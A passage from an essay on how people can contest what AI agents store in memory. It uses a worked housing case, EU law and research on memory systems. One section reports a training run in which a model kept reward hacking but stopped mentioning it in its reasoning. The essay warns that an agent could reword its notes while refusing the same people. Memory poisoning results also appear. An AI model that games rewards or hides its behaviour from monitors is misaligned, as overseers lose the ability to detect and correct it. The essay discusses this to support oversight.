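|---|---|---|
| False | "Pays late" recorded an announcement as if it were a habit. | Correct the entry |
| Stale | The label takes no account of punctual payments since April. | Update it or let it expire |
| Out of scope | A message about one month came to cover all dealings about money. | Narrow it |
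| Unauthorised | Nobody approved the label as grounds for refusing a plan. | Bar that use and decide again |
| Wrongly kept | The mother's illness, if a copy survives somewhere. | Delete it with all copies |
| Wrongly lost | The reason for the late payment. | Restore it, or let the tenant supply it |

The tenant would do better to argue mainly that the label is too broad, because this requires only comparing the label with what the tenant wrote, which concerned one month. If the tenant argues mainly that the label is false, the provider can reply that one late payment is enough to count as "unreliable", and the two sides may end up disputing what the word means.

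In this case, though, the provider has deleted the message, so the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that a system's operator should have to show that a decision was fair, rather than the person contesting it having to show that it was unfair. For memory, this would mean that a provider may not use an entry against anyone unless it can show what supports the entry. A link from the entry to the rent account would support a claim about payments, so the provider wouldn't need to keep every message forever, including those that contain someone's medical history.

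How much a tenant can enforce depends on what the provider writes down in advance. Kaminski and Urban (2021), whose scheme the same paper summarises, distinguish a contestation rule, which spells out details such as deadlines and notice, from a contestation standard, which only says that people may contest. They also distinguish purely procedural rights from those that include substantive grounds. If the housing provider promises only that tenants "may ask for a review", its staff can decide case by case what counts as a good objection. A promise to answer within 21 days and to remove any entry that goes beyond its source gives the tenant a deadline and a ground for removal to enforce.

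### Who decides

A member of the provider's staff who can change the outcome should hear the complaint first. That person needs the rent account, the tenant's statement and the history of the entry. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a second call to the same model is not automatically an independent check, and that a human reviewer who receives only the agent's summary can miss the same things the agent missed. A reviewer who reads only a file headed "unreliable payer" would probably uphold the refusal.

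The person who wrote the policy should not review complaints about it. The tenant may also be able to take the complaint to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court, depending on the country and the type of landlord.

The provider must also act as soon as the complaint arrives, because its 90-day rule will delete the September request and the agent's reply in December, possibly before anyone has reviewed them. It should save a copy of the memory as it stood at the time of the refusal, and suspend late fees and any other consequence of the refusal until the review ends.

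### The housing case, resolved

The tenant complains in October on grounds of scope and loss, and also asks the provider to examine the policy. The reviewer finds that the March rent arrived nine days late and that every later payment was on time. No source for the label "unreliable payer" remains. The provider reruns the request with and without the label, and the agent refuses far more often when the label is present. The reviewer upholds the complaint.

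The missing reason comes first, because the other repairs depend on it. The tenant still has the March message on their phone and shows it to the reviewer, who confirms that it gave notice and a reason but doesn't copy the part about the hospital.

The provider then replaces "unreliable payer" in the agent's memory with a correct and narrower entry: "Paid March rent nine days late, after giving notice and a reason. No other late payments." It also removes any summary that repeats the old label. It deletes the agent's note about refusing the plan too, since the agent might otherwise treat its own mistake as a reason to refuse again. The old wording stays in the complaint file, which the agent can't search, so that somebody can later check what happened.

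Next, a person makes the decision again. Rerunning the agent would be a poor remedy because, in the invented test, it refused about a quarter of requests even without the label. Shi and DiFranzo also don't count a retry as recovery, since repeating a task doesn't undo its real-world effects. The housing officer considers the request using the corrected record, approves the plan, and refunds the late fee the tenant has paid since September.

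The officer could still have refused, for example because the tenant's income didn't cover the instalments. Even then, the complaint would have been worthwhile, because the tenant would have a reason they could understand and dispute.

That settles the tenant's own case but leaves the June rule in place. Suppose the provider searches for other labels the rule produced and finds 140, of which 22 preceded a refusal. It should reopen those 22 cases without waiting for complaints, because most of the people affected don't know they have grounds to complain. It also changes the instruction so that the agent must record dates, numbers and any reason the tenant gives, and may not describe anyone's character. A person must approve any entry that can count against a tenant in a decision about money.

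Alfrink and colleagues would involve people earlier. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes their framework for contestable AI, which combines technical features, such as explanations and ways to request human review, with practices that begin before a system is in use. One is an "agonistic" approach to development, in which stakeholders who may disagree take part early enough to find problems before anyone suffers harm. A tenants' association that had seen the original instruction might have asked what would happen to someone who was late once.

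### When deletion would destroy evidence

In a variation of this case, the provider keeps messages for a year instead of 90 days, so it still holds the March message in October. The tenant has lost their own copy and needs the provider's for the appeal. Meanwhile, the mother learns that a landlord she has never dealt with has a record of her hospital stay, and asks the provider to delete it.

Both requests are reasonable, but the provider has a conflict of interest in choosing between them. If it deletes the message, it honours a privacy request but also destroys the best evidence against itself. Someone independent should make the choice, or at least be able to check it.

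That person should first ask what the appeal needs. If the tenant is appealing on scope, the message matters because it shows that the tenant gave notice about a single month. The provider can black out the words about the mother and keep the rest, which gives both people nearly everything they want.

Redaction doesn't work if the illness is the point in dispute. Suppose the provider's hardship policy excuses late payment only for a medical emergency in the family. The provider then has at least two options. It can seal the full message in the complaint file, where the reviewer can read it but the agent can't, and delete it when the time for appeals has passed. Or the reviewer can read the message, record that the reason qualifies under the policy, and have the message deleted immediately. The second option protects the mother's privacy sooner, but a court that later heard the case would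 have to take the reviewer's word that the reason qualified.

Keeping a sealed copy seems better while a real dispute is under way, because a mistaken finding about the hardship policy would otherwise be very hard to correct. The mother then has to wait, possibly for months, but the agent should stop using the message on the day she asks. Most of the risk to her comes from the agent retrieving the information or copying it into new summaries, and the appeal doesn't require the agent to do either.

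### What European law provides in late 2026

If the provider is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives the tenant several of these tools. The provider normally has one month to respond to a request.

| Right | What the tenant could obtain | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | The entries about them, and any available information on the source | The summarising instruction is not data about the tenant |
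| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of errors, and a statement that completes the record | An opinion is harder to prove inaccurate than a date |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of data that the provider has no valid ground to keep | Excludes data needed for legal claims |
| Restriction (Article 18) | A freeze on using an entry while the provider checks its accuracy | Temporary |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Human intervention, a chance to state their view, and a right to contest | Covers only solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |

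The mother has the same rights of access and erasure even though she has no account, and the regulation gives extra protection to health data. The exception for legal claims doesn't specify whose claim, which supports keeping a sealed copy for the tenant's case. It is less clear whether a complaint to the provider counts as a legal claim before anyone threatens to go to court.

Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, has applied these rights to agents. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) says an agent's memory must be designed from the start so that people can exercise all their GDPR rights over it, including access, rectification, erasure, restriction and objection. The guidance covers activity logs as well as the memory the agent works from, and notes that logs may hold data about people unconnected to the task. It also describes how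 organisations can divide memory by purpose, case and user, which would make it much easier to find what the agent holds about one tenant or the tenant's mother.

The AEPD also wants stored information, including summaries, to be up to date and free of contradictions, especially if the agent will use it to make decisions about people. "Unreliable payer" would fail that test if the rent account shows months of punctual payments. But this is one national regulator's guidance, and courts don't have to follow it.

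The right to contest an automated decision has become stronger. According to Metikoš and Van Domselaar, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism behind such a decision works, mainly so that they can contest it. But Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if a housing officer really considers each refusal before it goes out. The tenant might still rely on *SCHUFA* (2023), in which the court treated an automated credit score as a decision in itself where a lender drew strongly on it. An officer could rely on a two-word label in an agent's memory in much the same way.

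The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when the system only assists a human decision-maker. The right applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's list of these includes systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, but it doesn't name private landlords, so a housing agent may or may not qualify.

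Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law now in force postponed the duties for most listed high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay concerns the first three sections of chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026 had not changed, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a tenant who invoked Article 86 today could expect an argument about whether it covers any system yet.

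Orrick adds that systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The modification test suits agents with memory poorly, because an agent's behaviour may change a great deal as its notes accumulate, even if nobody modifies the software.

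The GDPR may change too, but for now the rights in the table remain the law. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data-protection rules. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and that negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

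Those negotiations may affect the right of access. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have let organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. In *Digitaler Omnibus*, Turki (2026) reports that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the proposal would weaken workers' data rights, and recalls that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work. A tenant who requests a file to win a rent dispute is in a similar position, and a provider could try to call the request an abuse.

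### Why memory policies are harder to reach

None of these rights gives the tenant a direct way to obtain or contest the June summarising rule. An access request returns data about the person who makes it, whereas the rule applies to everyone. The right to an explanation comes closer, because an account of how the mechanism works could include how the agent summarises messages. However, Articles 22 and 86 both apply only once there is a decision, so a tenant who has the label but has not yet been refused anything can't use either. The provider may also argue that its instructions are a trade secret.

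The law also deals better with information an agent wrongly kept than with information it wrongly lost. The GDPR requires organisations to hold as little information as they need for as short a time as they can, and it gives the tenant no general right to make an agent remember why a payment was late. The tenant can use the right to have an incomplete record completed, but only after discovering the omission.

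Regulators have more power over policies than individuals do. The GDPR's principles of accuracy and data minimisation apply to the provider's whole practice, and the AEPD says that organisations need clear and effective policies on what memory stores for each purpose. A data-protection authority can demand the summarising instruction and order the provider to change it. Any affected tenant can complain to the authority. A suitable non-profit body can also complain on the tenant's behalf, but it must be active in data protection, so a tenants' association might have to work with a digital-rights group.

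This route is slow, and it depends on a busy authority choosing to take up the case. Requiring organisations to publish their summarising instructions would be more direct, provided they also had to give reasoned answers to objections. A tenants' adviser could then have challenged the June rule as soon as the provider adopted it, months before the refusal.

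## When process transparency helps, and when it does not

A tenants' adviser could have used a published summarising rule because the rule itself was at fault, it was in plain language, and the provider would have had to answer objections to it. If any one of these had been missing, publishing the rule would have achieved much less. Seven conditions largely determine how useful process transparency is, and most hold only partly.

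### The fault lies in the memory

If the model would refuse the tenant whatever its notes contained, correcting the notes won't help. A provider can test for this across its whole caseload as well as for a single decision. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing an agent that keeps its accumulated memory with the same agent after a reset, on matched tasks. Applied to refusals, the effect of memory is

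$$\Delta P = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{accumulated memory}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{empty memory})$$

An average can hide this effect. Suppose memory makes the agent refuse 15 tenants it would otherwise have approved, and approve 15 it would otherwise have refused. The refusal rate doesn't change, so $\Delta P$ is zero, but memory changed 30 decisions. The provider should therefore compare results tenant by tenant, with several runs for each.

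A complaint about a memory entry doesn't need to show that the fault lies in memory alone. It never does, because an entry has an effect only through a model that responds to it. If correcting the entry would probably have changed the decision, then correcting it is a remedy, even if another model would have ignored the entry.

Reading the notes can't replace this test, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's wording poorly predicted the harm it caused. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that auditing memory may not be enough when the model itself is misaligned.

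### The memory is readable

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines how an agent improves from experience after deployment as updating the lasting state of its scaffold, its model's parameters, or both. People can read notes in the scaffold unless the system encrypts them, but they can't read parameters in the same way.

Suppose the housing provider stops keeping notes and retrains its model every month on closed cases. The model could learn to refuse people who have once paid late, without a written entry recording that rule. Deleting the March message wouldn't undo what the model had learned from it. Because one set of parameters serves every tenant, one person's history could affect how the agent treats somebody else. The provider could return to an earlier version of the model, but would lose everything the model had learned since.

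The tenant could still contest parts of this process, such as which cases the provider trained on, how it scored them, and how it tested the new version. But these are challenges to a training run that affects everybody, and no tenant could correct their own record.

Whether agents need to update their parameters to learn is an open question. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that they don't strictly have to. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback in normal use while their parameters stay fixed. It also describes ReasoningBank, an earlier system that records lessons from an agent's successes and failures, with reported gains on web and coding tasks.

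There is also evidence that written notes don't teach agents much. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems with having no memory. When the agent had to use experience from earlier tasks to solve new ones, the best system beat having no memory by only 1.33 percentage points. A developer who sees such results may decide to update the model's parameters instead.

But the memory systems did much better when the agent had to recall facts from earlier conversations. They all scored at least 14 points higher than having no memory, and usually far more. A housing agent mostly needs facts, such as who paid, when they paid and what they asked for. Moving those facts into parameters would stop the tenant from reading them, probably for little benefit. This argument is weaker for agents whose main job is to improve at a difficult skill.

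### The record comes from the system, not from the agent

Goel and colleagues also tested how well agents describe their own memory. In 320 scenarios, a user asked what the agent's memory held on some topic. A judge model scored whether the answer covered every relevant entry, gave each entry's source, said whether it was still current, and left out invented or unrelated details. The five systems scored between 65.90% and 84.00%. The scores don't show whether the agent failed to retrieve the entries or failed to report them properly.

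Many tenants may find a plain answer that is mostly right more useful than a perfect log they can't follow, which is a good reason to let people ask the agent first. But this doesn't justify relying on the answer in a dispute, because the tenant can't tell which parts are missing or wrong.

Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system, not the agent, should be responsible for a person's information. An agent will use whatever information helps it finish its task, and text it reads can manipulate it. Several agents may also share one memory, and then the information is only as safe as the most careless agent keeps it. Keeping an independent record is technically feasible, since their test software logs every memory operation and everything the agent saw, so a researcher can trace any score back to its causes.

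A system's record can still mislead. MilaMem, the memory system that Goel and colleagues built for their experiments, lists which entries it hid after a deletion request, but doesn't confirm that it hid every other mention of the same fact. A dishonest provider could also edit a log before handing it over. One safeguard would be to send a hash of the log to an outside body each day. If the provider later changed the log, its hash would no longer match the one sent earlier.

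### Pressure on the record does not distort it

Many agents write their own notes. If a provider penalises notes that look bad, the notes may improve while the decisions stay the same.

The closest evidence comes from another kind of record, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that people can monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

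*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved greatly. But the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

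*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

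The same thing could happen to notes, although this was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, and reasoning is not memory. If the housing provider trains its agent to avoid entries that auditors flag, the agent might write "standard follow-up" instead of "unreliable payer" for the same people and still refuse them. Models may also be getting better at controlling what they reveal. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

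This argument doesn't rule out every challenge to a note, even though each one puts some pressure on the record. Correcting an entry changes only the memory, and doesn't train the model to write differently unless the provider feeds corrections back into training. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A provider could adopt the same policy for notes, correcting them freely but keeping auditors' objections out of the training signal.

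After the tenant's complaint, the provider told its agent not to describe anyone's character. The provider should check whom the agent refuses as well as what it writes, because the agent could drop such labels and still refuse the same people. In that case, the instruction would have changed only the file's wording. Logs of what the agent retrieved are also harder to distort than the file, because software writes them, not the model.

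### Keeping the record does not defeat forgetting

To explain how an entry changed, a system has to keep some information about the earlier versions. MilaMem keeps too much for some purposes. It has a searchable store and a raw log of everything it receives. Deleting an entry only hides it from searches of the store, and the original text stays in the log. That suits a researcher who wants to reconstruct an experiment, but a housing provider that worked this way would still hold the news about the mother's illness after agreeing to delete it.

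A deletion log that stores hashes instead of text, as MaRS can, avoids this, but short text can still be guessed. Anyone who obtains the log can compute the hashes of likely sentences, such as "mother is in hospital", and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents such guessing. An independent body could hold the key, so that the tenant could still have their own copy of a message checked against the log. Other details in the log also need care, because a line such as "health information deleted, 3 June" reveals that there was health information to delete.

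A hash can't recover a message that nobody has kept, so resolving a serious dispute may still require a sealed copy of the text. If the provider never sets an end date for that copy, the mother gets no deletion.

### Someone has the time and skill to look

*Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. No one noticed Lita's faulty memory throughout its deployment, and the developers interviewed for MemoSync rarely read their agents' notes. The audience for a housing agent is unlikely to be more attentive.

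A small audience can achieve a lot if it chooses well what to read. Suppose the provider's agent holds 100,000 entries, and 140 of them are labels that the June rule produced. An adviser who reads 300 entries at random, at half a minute each, needs two and a half hours. The chance of finding at least one of the labels is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{140}{100{,}000}\right)^{300} \approx 34\%$$

so the adviser would probably miss the problem. Now suppose that the provider refused 400 requests over the same period, and that 22 of the refusals followed one of these labels. If the adviser reads the entries behind 50 refusals chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 22 is about 95%. This takes longer per case, but it concentrates on the notes that may have harmed someone.

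The adviser would read other tenants' files, so the provider would have to remove names or have an independent auditor read them instead. The provider also must not choose the sample. Because the method relies on a recorded refusal, it would miss a tenant whom the agent answered more slowly or less helpfully because of a note.

Documentation can reduce the skill required. Goel and colleagues have developed a standard card that describes how a memory system works, how it performs in tests, and what control people have over it. An adviser could use the card to find out whether the system keeps a deletion log before spending a day asking for one, though the card wouldn't reveal a bad entry.

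### Rules that need no reader

Some protections work even if nobody reads the files. Goel and colleagues put MilaMem inside a governance layer, which is software that checks entries against written rules. A retention rule determines whether the system may store a new entry, and a recall rule determines whether the agent may see an entry found by a search. In these experiments, a language model applied rules written in ordinary language, such as "Do not retain the user's health information".

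In the privacy test, the agent had to write a message using what it remembered about its user. Its memory contained some details that were appropriate to share with the recipient and others that were not. The recall rule let sensitive information through only when the task clearly needed it. In a separate test, each of twelve users banned one category of fact from memory. The last test covered memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading content to influence the agent's later answers. One rule screened new entries for suspected poison, and another screened entries that the agent was about to see.

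| Test | Without rules | With rules | What the rules cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent leaked private details | 57.61% | 31.82% | Helpful answers fell from 74.90% to 70.10% |
| Banned facts that the system could later recall | At most 100% | At most 15.63% | Recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84.47% |
| Poisoning attacks that the agent resisted | 40.00% | 88.61% | Not measured |

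The privacy rule roughly halved leaks and raised the share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks from 30.86% to 45.95%, the highest of any system tested but still less than half. The retention rule alone raised resistance to poisoning to 85.00%, and the recall rule alone raised it to 82.22%, so the second check added only a few points to the first. The judge models that scored most of the tests had not been compared with human judges, and each result comes from one configuration of one system.

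These rules would have protected the mother but not the tenant. They accept or reject whole entries, so a ban on health information would have kept out the entire March message, including the notice and the promise to pay. It would have let "pays late" through, because those words don't mention health. Later, the recall rule would probably have shown the agent "unreliable payer", since payment information is relevant to a decision about a payment plan. Goel and colleagues suggest extending the rules to remove one fact from an entry and keep the rest, which would have suited this case much better.

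The experiments show the value of governing memory but not of letting stakeholders contest how it is governed, because the experimenters supplied the rules and nobody objected to one or tried to improve it. All the memory also belonged to a single user, whereas a housing provider holds information about thousands of people who don't control it. Still, the results make contestation look more worthwhile, since they suggest that people who get a short written rule changed can change what an agent does.

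### A challenge can change the outcome

A person can find and prove a fault but still get no remedy, sometimes for technical reasons. Goel and colleagues gave agents chains of related facts, then had the user ask them to change one fact and delete another. A request counted as successful only if the agent had known the fact beforehand and afterwards answered as the user wanted, including on questions about facts that depended on the changed one. MilaMem carried out 47% of deletion requests, Letta 19%, and the other three systems none. No system succeeded with more than 3.66% of edits.

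These figures partly reflect how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its ID, but the test setup didn't give the agent that function. A provider's engineer could therefore do better than a tenant who types "please forget that". Goel and colleagues recommend giving people a direct way to delete or correct entries. Whatever method it uses, the provider should test the result by asking the agent questions that depend on the corrected fact.

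The obstacle can also be organisational. If a complaints officer has the authority to correct the file but not to reverse a refusal, the tenant may end up with an accurate record and still no payment plan. On a dignitarian view, hearing the complaint still has some value. But a hearing that could never affect the decision is hard to distinguish from a performance, and people who go through one may be less willing to complain again.

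It must be possible for a challenge to succeed, even if most fail. If a provider rejects 95 of 100 complaints, its decisions may be good or its reviewers may be biased. An outsider who reviews a sample of the rejected complaints can help tell which. It also helps to know whether any complaint has ever led the provider to change a rule.

### Seeing is not governing

A more basic criticism is that transparency is the wrong goal. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people often treat seeing a system as if it meant knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They set out ten limitations of this ideal and doubt that opening a "black box" would ever be sufficient. They point out, for example, that disclosure achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power to act on it, and that an organisation can hide things by releasing so much material that nobody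 can find what matters. They also note that what people see at one moment may be a poor guide to a system that keeps changing.

All of this applies to a page that lists only an agent's current memories. A housing provider could even cite such a page as proof of its openness.

Procedural alignment can answer much of the criticism because it requires more than making the memory visible. A version history records changes over time, and reruns can reveal what an entry does. A reviewer who can reverse the decision gives the tenant some power. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, supports this approach, arguing that the debate about algorithmic accountability focuses too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity. Johnson describes accountability as a social practice involving actors, forums, and shared beliefs and norms. In the housing case, the forum is the complaints procedure,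 and the shared norm might be that nobody should lose a payment plan over one late payment.

This answers only part of the criticism. The provider may have bought the agent to cut arrears quickly, told staff to refuse doubtful cases, and set rents that many tenants can't afford. None of that appears in the agent's memory, even if the log is complete. An appeals procedure also leaves most of the work to the person harmed, unless an association or a regulator takes it on. People may also argue about how the agent words its notes when they actually disagree about who should get a payment plan.

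### Checking the conditions

| Condition | Sign that it holds | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The fault lies in the memory | Correcting the entry changes the decision over repeated runs | Complain to whoever chose the model or wrote its instructions |
| The memory is readable | People can open the stored text and its earlier versions | Contest the training data and the tests; keep facts about individuals out of the parameters |
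| The record comes from the system | Software logs what the agent wrote, deleted and retrieved | Treat the agent's account as a lead, and rerun the decision |
| Pressure does not distort the record | Decisions improve along with the notes | Stop training on auditors' objections, and judge the agent by its decisions |
| The record does not defeat forgetting | Deleted text is gone from logs and backups by a stated date | Log deletions without the text, or seal the text and set an end date |
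| Someone has the time and skill to look | Outsiders find faults that nobody had complained about | Pay an adviser or auditor, sample refusals first, and add automatic rules |
| A challenge can change the outcome | Some complaints have reversed a decision or changed a rule | Give an independent reviewer the power to reverse decisions, or go to a regulator |
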